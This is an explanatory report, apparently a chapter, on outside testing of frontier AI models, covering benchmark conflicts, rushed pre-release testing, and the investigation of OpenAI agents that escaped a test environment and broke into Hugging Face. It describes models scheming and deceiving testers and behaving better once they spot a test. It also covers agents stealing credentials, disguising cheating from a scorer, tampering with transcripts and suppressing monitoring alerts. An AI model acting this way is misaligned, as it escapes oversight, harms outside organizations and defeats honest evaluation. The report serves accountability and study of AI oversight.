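Developers also compete on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that every model can attempt. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

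Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that it should have pushed harder for permission. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

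The released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The lower score doesn't prove cheating, because the released model differed from the announced one, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But the undisclosed funding made an innocent explanation harder to believe, and it damaged Epoch's reputation as well as OpenAI's.

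Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and access, and it withholds some problems from the company to check for an unfair advantage. But the disclosure and the second test did not undo the publicity OpenAI received in December 2024.

### How rankings can speed up a release

A safety grade can increase the loss a developer expects from releasing early, but a ranking of the best-performing models can increase the gain. In the earlier invented example, the developer waited because its expected loss of $100 million exceeded the $60 million gain. If first place on a leaderboard brought in another $50 million from customers and investors, the gain would rise to $110 million and the developer would release the model now.

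Arena's rules add a small push in the same direction. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that gets a score before release has two weeks to make the model available, or Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can evaluate it again. The rule stops developers from advertising models that nobody else can use. But if a developer finds a serious fault during those two weeks and delays release past the deadline to fix it, the model loses its place.

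Money can strengthen the effect. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which investors give more money to developers with high scores. The developers learn what the benchmarks reward and spend their budgets on it. The benchmarks give too much weight to reasoning and coding, relative to customers' needs, and later in the simulation they give too little to safety. Dave and colleagues built these features into the model, so the results can suggest what to look for in the real industry but aren't evidence that it happens there.

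They also tested a common remedy, keeping the benchmark's questions secret. This brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. Secret questions make it harder to train for a test but don't help if the test measures the wrong things.

No developer seems to have admitted to cutting safety work to rank higher on a leaderboard. Developers would race even without leaderboards, since customers can try the products and compare them. But the Llama 4 episode shows that a large developer will put effort into its ranking, so it is plausible that some would hurry to improve theirs.

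Even a safety ranking can help a company sell its models sooner. One of the AI Safety Index's reviewers warned of "safety-washing," in which companies present their products as safer than rivals' even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks. The highest grade in the index is a C+, but a customer who is nervous about AI may still choose the company that earned it and feel reassured.

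## Outside tests before release and the releases that were held back

There seems to be no public case of a leading developer delaying an AI model because of an outside evaluator's findings. Developers have held models back, and OpenAI canceled one in September 2026, but they cited their own tests or standards. The table lists five decisions. Apollo Research is a British organization that tests AI models for deception, and AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.

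| AI model | Outside finding | What the developer did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Apollo: an early version was too deceptive to use | Released a later version | It already knew of the problem and had worked on it |
| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | OpenAI cited none | Slowed the release | Its own tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI cited none | Canceled the release | Its own standards |
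| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | AISI: it broke into a hardened test network every time | Had already released it | – |
| Anthropic's next model (November 2026) | METR: Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before | Delayed training by at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

Outside findings have led to product changes, though. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some had led to fixes. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also credits both outside testers and its own with finding ways around the model's safeguards so that it could fix them. Such fixes can protect people, but they burden a developer much less than a delay would.

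### How invited testing works

An evaluator can test an unreleased AI model only if the developer invites it. After the two sides agree on terms, the developer gives the evaluator access. The evaluator tests the model and reports its findings to the developer. The developer often summarizes them in a system card, a report it publishes with a new model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, describes three uses for outside testers. They can check the developer's work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning. They can try their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. They can also supply expertise the developer lacks, for example on biological weapons. An evaluator who only repeats the developer's tests is unlikely to find a danger the developer never thought of.

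The Forum says its members bring in outside evaluators at the time and level of depth they expect to be most informative. The developer therefore decides who does the testing, when it happens, and how thorough it is. The Forum also says few organizations can do this work well, so a developer that wants a thorough test has few evaluators to choose from.

AISI doesn't depend on developers for its income, and it had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in the two years before its first trends report. But it is a research body and can't forbid a release. Private evaluators can't forbid one either, but they can advise the developer and, if their contract allows it, publish their findings.

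Evaluators often test an early version of a model because the developer is still training it. Early testing leaves time to fix faults, but the fixes, or further training, may change the model's behavior in ways the evaluator never sees. Testing the final version avoids this problem, but by then the developer has usually prepared the launch, so a bad result is harder to act on.

### From months to days

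In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, down from months. GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of testing, while some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

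Automation helps because a computer can run many tests at once, but rare faults still take a lot of testing to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts at a task. An evaluator with time for 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With time for only 300, the chance falls to 26%. Newer models can also work on a single task for hours, which makes each attempt slower to run and review.

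Test periods in 2026 varied widely. Apollo received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, according to Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic released the model 12 days later, on February 5. METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, but it was studying the speed of the company's research rather than clearing a product for sale. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators by September, and that many questions about the evaluators' methods and independence remained open.

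### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in situations where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. Apollo concluded that the model "schemes and deceives at such high rates" that Anthropic should not use it internally or release it publicly. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading software, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Many of the scenarios were extreme, and Apollo thought the model's efforts would probably have failed in practice (Wiggers 2025, *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic’s Claude*).

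Anthropic published the advice in its *System Card* (2025) on May 22, the day it released the finished model. The company said the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions. Its own tests had found similar behavior, and it had already been working on a fix. But Anthropic did not have Apollo repeat the assessment on the final version, so the public had to rely mainly on the company's own tests for evidence that the fix worked.

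Anthropic followed Apollo's advice in a narrow sense, since it did not release the version Apollo had warned about. But if Anthropic already knew of the fault, it would probably have fixed it anyway. Apollo's report may have made the repair more urgent or more thorough. Judging the report's effect would require knowing what Anthropic planned to release, and when, before it heard from Apollo.

Anthropic also took a risk by publishing such harsh advice, which soon made headlines. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for publishing their safety reports late or not at all. Criticism for a missing report may be easier to bear than a headline about a scheming AI model. If so, developers have a reason to keep evaluators' worst findings out of their system cards.

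### Two OpenAI models held back

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 after its own tests could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It added safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Anthropic meanwhile insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, Axios reported, so OpenAI could not count on its main rival to wait.

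OpenAI began releasing the model on September 3, first to selected organizations and then to paying customers. It kept the strongest hacking features for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

An outside test supports OpenAI's view that the model was unusually capable. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tasked AI models with attacking real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category. Results like these let outsiders check OpenAI's judgment, but OpenAI attributed the slowdown to its own tests.

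The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back with them, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The concerns arose during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

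On the same day, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, had attempted unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The attacks targeted software that other programs rely on. This resembles Jain's complaint that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions, but AISI tested a different model, and no public evidence connects its finding to OpenAI's decision. OpenAI may have seen AISI's results before canceling the release, or its own staff may have discovered the problem separately.

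The cancellation shows that a large developer will sometimes give up a planned release even under strong race pressure. It is evidence for the value of internal tests and of staff with the authority to act on them. OpenAI may also have feared outside criticism for releasing a deceptive model, but it has not said so. OpenAI did not lose a whole generation of products, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

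### AISI's result after the launch

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported on December 1 that both models had broken into AISI's most difficult simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, this one had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

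The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result suggests what might happen if someone got around the safeguards, or if a model used inside a company without them went out of control. It doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do.

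AISI published too late to affect the launch of either model. OpenAI could have learned of the results earlier, but on September 1 it had already put GPT-6 Astra in its highest danger category for cyberattacks. AISI's finding supported that rating without forcing OpenAI to change it. As of early December, OpenAI does not seem to have withdrawn either model.

The finding was more useful to people who defend computer networks. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised AISI on its test networks, told organizations to reassess their defenses immediately. An outside test can reduce harm without delaying a model, but defenders would have had more time to prepare if they had learned the result before launch.

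### METR's assessment and Anthropic's delay

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

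METR's main measurement combined scores from many benchmarks and gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI. Readers can't fully check these judgments, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

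On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR did not tell Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model.

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. He adds that no safety or security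 incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

The timing of the November delay, announced 25 days after METR's report, does not show that the report caused it. Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the reasons he gave for the delay were not METR's findings. When members of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the report, White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, broadly accepted METR's conclusions in her reply of December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). She linked the accelerating pace of AI to Amodei's September appeal but did not credit METR with the delay.

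The order of events doesn't rule out METR's influence either. Anthropic must have seen the findings before November 5 to remove confidential material, and METR's team had been talking to Anthropic's staff since August. The assessment could have strengthened the case of employees who already wanted a delay. The public evidence is consistent with a large effect, a small one, or none.

It is also unclear how much the delay slowed Anthropic down. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports forecasters' estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only about two or three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, so waiting six weeks for one large training run did not necessarily put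 the whole company six weeks behind.

### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a group of humans.

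Suppose a model would deceive its user in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, but it recognizes 80% of an evaluator's tests as tests and behaves well in all of those. The evaluator will see deception in only 2% of the tests. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind will make the 2% estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate of 10%.

Apollo did not formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because of this problem. In early testing it found no extreme misbehavior, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo decided it could not learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, and Anthropic released the model without its assessment. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model, METR also worried that the model had weakened the evidence by recognizing tests.

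Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, for example by using real code and realistic mistakes. Researchers can also suppress the patterns inside a model that seem to represent being in a test, then see whether its behavior gets worse. But that requires access to the model's inner workings, which invited evaluators often don't have.

### Use inside the company

A developer's staff may use a new model for weeks or months before customers can. During that time the model may write code, run experiments and have access to the company's computers. A test of the final version comes too late to prevent harm from this early use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

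Developers have begun to add checks at this stage. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. Amodei says that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. These checks come at the right time, but outsiders can't judge them without access during training.

### Whether expecting scrutiny changes decisions

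Outside scrutiny might delay a release even if no evaluator reports anything alarming. Managers who expect a tough test may start their own tests earlier, or drop a model they think would fail. Bova's vigilant incentives reward this kind of deterrence, but the public would see almost none of it.

Amodei writes that when people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail." This is one way reputation might influence rivals, and it fits the idea that employees can penalize companies for a poor safety record. But Amodei runs a company that benefits from this account, and his essay gives no example that an outsider could check.

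METR's repeated reviews of Anthropic offer some public evidence, though it is mixed. In May 2026, METR found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and poorly framed. METR was more favorable about the August report, possibly because its criticism had led Anthropic to do better work. But METR also had much more access the second time, and that alone might explain the change.

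Anthropic's wording in August suggests that scrutiny has limits. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic presumably expected an outside reviewer to see both versions, yet it still published the more reassuring one.

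Internal records would be better evidence. If a company moved its release date within days of receiving an evaluator's report, and the minutes recorded the report as the reason, that would be strong evidence that the evaluator influenced the decision. Lawsuits and whistleblowers sometimes make such records public. Developers could also provide evidence by writing down, before a test begins, the planned release date and the results that would change it. They could give the document to someone outside the company to publish after the launch.

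An experiment like the one in Gujarat could measure the effect of expecting a test. A developer would randomly choose which product updates would face outside testing, and tell its teams the result before they began their own checks. Independent testers would later examine all the updates without knowing which group each belonged to. If teams that expected outside testing left fewer faults or postponed more launches, the expectation was probably the cause. The experiment would need dozens of minor updates, because a developer with four major releases a year would have only two in each group.

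## METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. Hundreds of agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own, got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. It told the public the next day.

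Eight days later, OpenAI let outside investigators study what the agents had done. Their report describes the agents' behavior in detail but contains much less about why OpenAI failed to stop them, because the terms of the investigation excluded that question.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They agreed on terms with OpenAI on July 29, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26. These were the main terms:

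- The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, spread over three visits.
- OpenAI set the period they could study, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the records they reviewed dated from July 7 or later.
- They could answer seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added a seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the behavior.
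- They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the records, worth about $400,000.
- OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work.

The last of these terms allowed redaction, the removal of material before publication at the developer's request. The two sides tried to agree on wording for marking OpenAI's redactions. The investigators could also state at the top of the report whether anything important had been removed without being marked, and they wrote that nothing had. One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI also allowed only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to the company had contained more than 100.

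The investigators therefore had only partial editorial control over their published report. OpenAI could remove evidence for their conclusions, although it could not write the conclusions itself. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned), which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more, for a total of about 1,300. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a stage in the agents' project was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work. If the investigation had ended on July 31 as planned, they might have published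 that mistake. The prospect of a public complaint about missing data may have encouraged OpenAI to supply more, although the investigators describe its staff as forthcoming.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so to check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages to one another at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents whose transcripts they had wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check still relied on OpenAI for the messages.

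### What the outsiders added

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It drew on the investigators' work, but the investigators did not see it before publication and did not check its claims. The table compares the two reports.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the attack | Agents thought Hugging Face might have solutions and other material for their tasks | Agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could disguise their cheating |
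| Cooperation | Agents shared tools and stolen credentials on an improvised message board | About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Warnings before the attack | Staff saw several, starting in May | Mostly outside the terms |
| Attack on OpenAI's own computers on July 19 | Agents gained wide control of some research systems | Outside the terms |

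The outside investigators' most important correction was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool a check for cheating. In July, The Decoder had summarized OpenAI's first account as agents breaking in to steal solutions. The investigators found that within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. But the agents believed that the scoring system would also read the records of their work and fail them for cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

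A developer might have fixed the problem by hiding the answers better if the agents had only been trying to get them. But agents that try to make cheating look honest may also tamper with the evidence people use to supervise them. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of tampering, though, and found that when agents reasoned about altering transcripts, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

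OpenAI's staff had already described the message board on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference, and shown some of the agents' messages, so the outsiders did not discover it. But OpenAI's written report left out examples of the messages and the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

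OpenAI's report did include the facts that reflect worst on its management. Around May 26, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and agents escaped again the next day. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

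Readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account of this sequence. The company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. METR and Redwood had no mandate to ask why staff let the tests continue.

The limit on dates also kept the investigators from seeing evidence about OpenAI's next product, GPT-6 Astra. Some of the agents that attacked OpenAI's own computers on July 19 ran on a model from the same family as Astra. OpenAI says the two models had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior. OpenAI began releasing Astra eight days after the reports came out, so the investigation did not delay the release for long, if at all.

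Other disclosures came from outsiders who had no agreement with OpenAI. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI had known about the hijacking for months. In a letter that Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published on September 9, the senator asked why OpenAI had not disclosed such incidents and what part its Safety and Security Committee had played in its work with independent auditors.

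Before the investigation, METR had proposed that inquiries of this kind ask whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern. The August terms left that question out, but later disclosures suggest that there was a broader pattern. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations to unwanted activity by its agents.

### Objections to the terms

Critics argued that the investigation was too narrow and not truly independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed to only a short list of questions and kept the power to redact, yet it could tell the public that independent experts had examined the incident. It could also refuse to invite the investigators back. When an airliner crashes in the United States, by contrast, federal investigators have the legal power to demand evidence, and the airline can't edit their report.

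The investigators concede part of this. In a footnote they write that METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They still stand by their findings and call the exercise an "excellent precedent." Few evaluators admit so openly that the need for future access affected a report, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher without that need.

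The investigation also fell short of METR's own call, a few weeks earlier, for companies to find out what motives lay behind serious misbehavior and how training had produced them. The August report covers the motives but not the training. The investigators also couldn't run the research model that supplied about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they couldn't change its instructions and see whether it still misbehaved. OpenAI said it had locked the model away from its own researchers too. The investigators did find that the test had probably contributed to the misbehavior, because an estimated 30 to 40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the required way.

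Time also limited the investigation. Many transcripts were as long as a shelf of books, so the investigators had AI agents read them and pick out passages for people to check. These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often biased in favor of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

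The investigators caught that error but expect they missed others. They did not notice their AI analysts lying, but admit they might not have detected it. Having another developer's model reread a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check.

The main findings still have value despite these weaknesses. The investigators counted agents and messages using a large set of records, and they explain their method. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain because it depends more on passages that the AI analysts selected. The greatest harm from OpenAI's terms was that questions about the company's own conduct went unasked.

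### Marriage, former employers and effective altruism

METR says it doesn't take funding from the leading AI developers. This avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted mortgage ratings and Gujarat's pollution audits. The free computing from OpenAI was a smaller conflict, because METR could use it only for the investigation. But the investigators say they could not have done the job in the time available without AI help, so they depended on OpenAI for both AI tools and evidence.

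A ban on payments doesn't cover personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That timing rules out the plainest conflict, a spouse on the board during the investigation, but the reply leaves open when Christiano and OpenAI began to discuss the seat. Under US rules for auditors of public companies, nobody can work on a company's audit while their spouse sits on its board. The August investigation would meet that standard, but the same investigator could not lead another one at OpenAI now.

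METR also has ties to people it might have to judge. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked on alignment at OpenAI until 2022, according to Wikiwand, a mirror of Wikipedia. She then set up METR's predecessor inside Christiano's research center, and the group became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. More recently, an Anthropic employee left to join METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models. Someone who has trained such models does know where to look for problems. But former employees may still have friends at the company or own shares in it, a financial tie that a ban on payments doesn't remove.

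Critics also say that METR's staff share an outlook, and link some of the staff to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. METR's replies about money and timing don't address the criticism about outlook.

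The two kinds of tie would bias a report in opposite directions, since a friend of OpenAI might play down the incident and someone who already expected a catastrophe might exaggerate it. The August report contains some evidence that the investigators did not exaggerate. They included the reassuring finding that agents were trying to fool a scoring system rather than people, and they warned that their AI analysts might have overstated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. But this evidence is unlikely to persuade an official who distrusts the whole group, so the ties can weaken METR's credibility even if they never changed a finding.

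The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor with no obvious link to effective altruism, evaluates AI systems for clients and presumably wants to keep their business. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, but a developer would benefit from judging a rival harshly. Two evaluators with different sponsors and views would be more convincing if they reached the same conclusion from the same records.

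### What happened before the report

Much of the pressure on OpenAI began before METR published its findings. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model on July 25, four days before the investigators arrived. By August 4, fifteen state attorneys general had told the company to keep all records of the incident, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also slowed its work on frontier models before the two reports appeared. The investigators had given OpenAI private drafts by then, which could have influenced the slowdown, but no public evidence shows that they did.

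Officials also had an imprecise account of events. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI had kept it for internal research. An independent account can correct such errors even when it didn't prompt officials to act.

People began sharing the report in alarm within hours, according to Platformer, and over the next few days it contributed to a debate about whether lawmakers should work faster on ways to slow frontier development. An essay by Cotra helped prompt that debate.

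The investigation's most likely practical result is the promises that developers made in September. Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models. In mid-September OpenAI published a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. By early October it had also committed to letting outside safety auditors work inside the company. These commitments extended what METR and Redwood had just done, and their visit had shown that a developer could open its records without losing control of its secrets. But the wiki hijacking and other incidents gave developers reasons to promise more openness regardless of the investigation. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, welcomed the companies' steps but objected that they were "only based on their goodwill."

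### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the break-in. On October 9 OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's computer infrastructure, which a company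 would have good reason to protect after a break-in.

The researchers gave their side in a joint letter on October 8 and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The letter says Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

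Neither side has published documents that would settle the matter. Wang's account doesn't involve METR, which fits OpenAI's claim of several violations and makes it less likely that contact with METR explains every dismissal. Korbak's account is more worrying for evaluators because, if it is accurate, OpenAI dismissed the person it had assigned to help an outside investigation over how he did that job.

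The law probably offers the researchers little protection. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a concern inside the company, but not those who give information to the press or to a private group such as METR.

The dismissals could make later investigations harder, whatever the real reasons for them were. METR and Redwood had relied on nine OpenAI researchers who talked to them in some depth and on staff who collected data for them. Employees who aren't sure what OpenAI allows them to share may now say less. The three dismissed researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. A written list of what staff may share, agreed before an investigation starts, would protect the company's secrets and the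 people who answer questions.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than a critical report would.

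Bonta's suit resulted mainly from the break-in. He said in early September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start," according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A year earlier he had cleared OpenAI's restructuring in an agreement that required security commitments, so he had his own reason to pursue the company. He issued a subpoena around October 1. His suit also draws on OpenAI's later disclosures, including one in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts from its monitoring systems.

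METR's findings may have helped California Attorney General Bonta describe the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes coordinated actions by hundreds of agents, which matches the investigators' count. But his central charge is that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack and ignored or missed the signs. The terms of the investigation excluded most of the evidence on that charge.

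The report has also been useful to OpenAI. In response to the suit, company spokesperson Drew Pusateri listed the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps OpenAI had taken since the incident. Developers will be more willing to invite evaluators if they get some credit for it, and METR had wanted its investigation to encourage such invitations. But the suit is about OpenAI's safeguards and its response, which the review it cited had not examined.

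Bonta and OpenAI differ on how the company learned that it had lost control of its agents. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August report describes an alert from the company's own monitoring tool on July 19 and an exchange with Hugging Face the next day that connected the alert to the attack. A court may now have to establish the order of events from witnesses and documents, since no independent investigator has published an account of it.

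## Outside assessors working inside the companies

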